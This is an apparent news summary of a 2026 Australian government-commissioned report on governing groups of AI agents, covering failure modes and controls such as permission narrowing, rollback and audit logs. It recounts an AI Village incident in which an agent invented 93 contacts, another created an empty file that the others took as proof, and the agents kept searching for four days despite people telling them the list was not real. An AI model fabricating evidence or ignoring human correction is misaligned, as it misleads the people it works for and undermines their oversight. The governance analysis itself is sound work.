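The Gradient Institute, an Australian research organization, produced Reid and colleagues' report for Australia's Department of Industry, Science and Resources, which published it on 10 August 2026. The report describes ways in which groups of agents can fail and lists possible controls for each, leaving organizations to choose according to the cost and the possible harm. It makes no policy recommendations and does not commit the government to any course of action.

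The report supports part of the case for looking beyond single agents. It argues that some failures cannot be divided among individual agents, so an organization has to govern the system they form together. It does not conclude that authorization alone should govern that system. It discusses failures between agents separately from authorization, which it defines as ensuring that each agent acts with a mandate from a principal.

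Besides repeating authorization checks at each privileged action, the report suggests narrowing an agent's permissions whenever another agent delegates work to it. If somebody changes or withdraws a permission during a long job, the change should interrupt the agents that depend on that permission. For failures between agents, the suggestions include checking the final result against the user's original task and saving earlier states that the system can return to. Logs of the whole chain of actions, with a separate identity for each running agent, would help investigators find what went wrong. The report acknowledges that sometimes no single agent is at fault, because the harm comes from many individually reasonable actions.

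Reid and colleagues also cite two other pieces of official guidance from 2026 on governing single agents, which they treat as a starting point for governing groups. Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority published a governance framework for AI agents in January, and the Australian Signals Directorate and its partners in the Five Eyes intelligence alliance issued advice on adopting agents. Reid and colleagues add that the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, which more than 30 countries back, found that interactions between agents introduce further risks.

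In one of their examples, neither permission checks nor locks would have prevented the failure. In mid-2025, four agents in a public experiment called the AI Village were organizing an event. One of them, running OpenAI's o3, invented a list of 93 contacts. When it asked another agent to look up the list, that agent created an empty file with a suitable name, and the others took the file as proof that the list existed. They spent four days searching for the list, although people repeatedly told them it was not real.

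The agents were allowed to create and read files, and no agent overwrote another's work or relied on an old version. The current version of the file was empty. Reid and colleagues suggest labelling shared files with who created them and on what evidence, but they do not consider any available control a complete solution.
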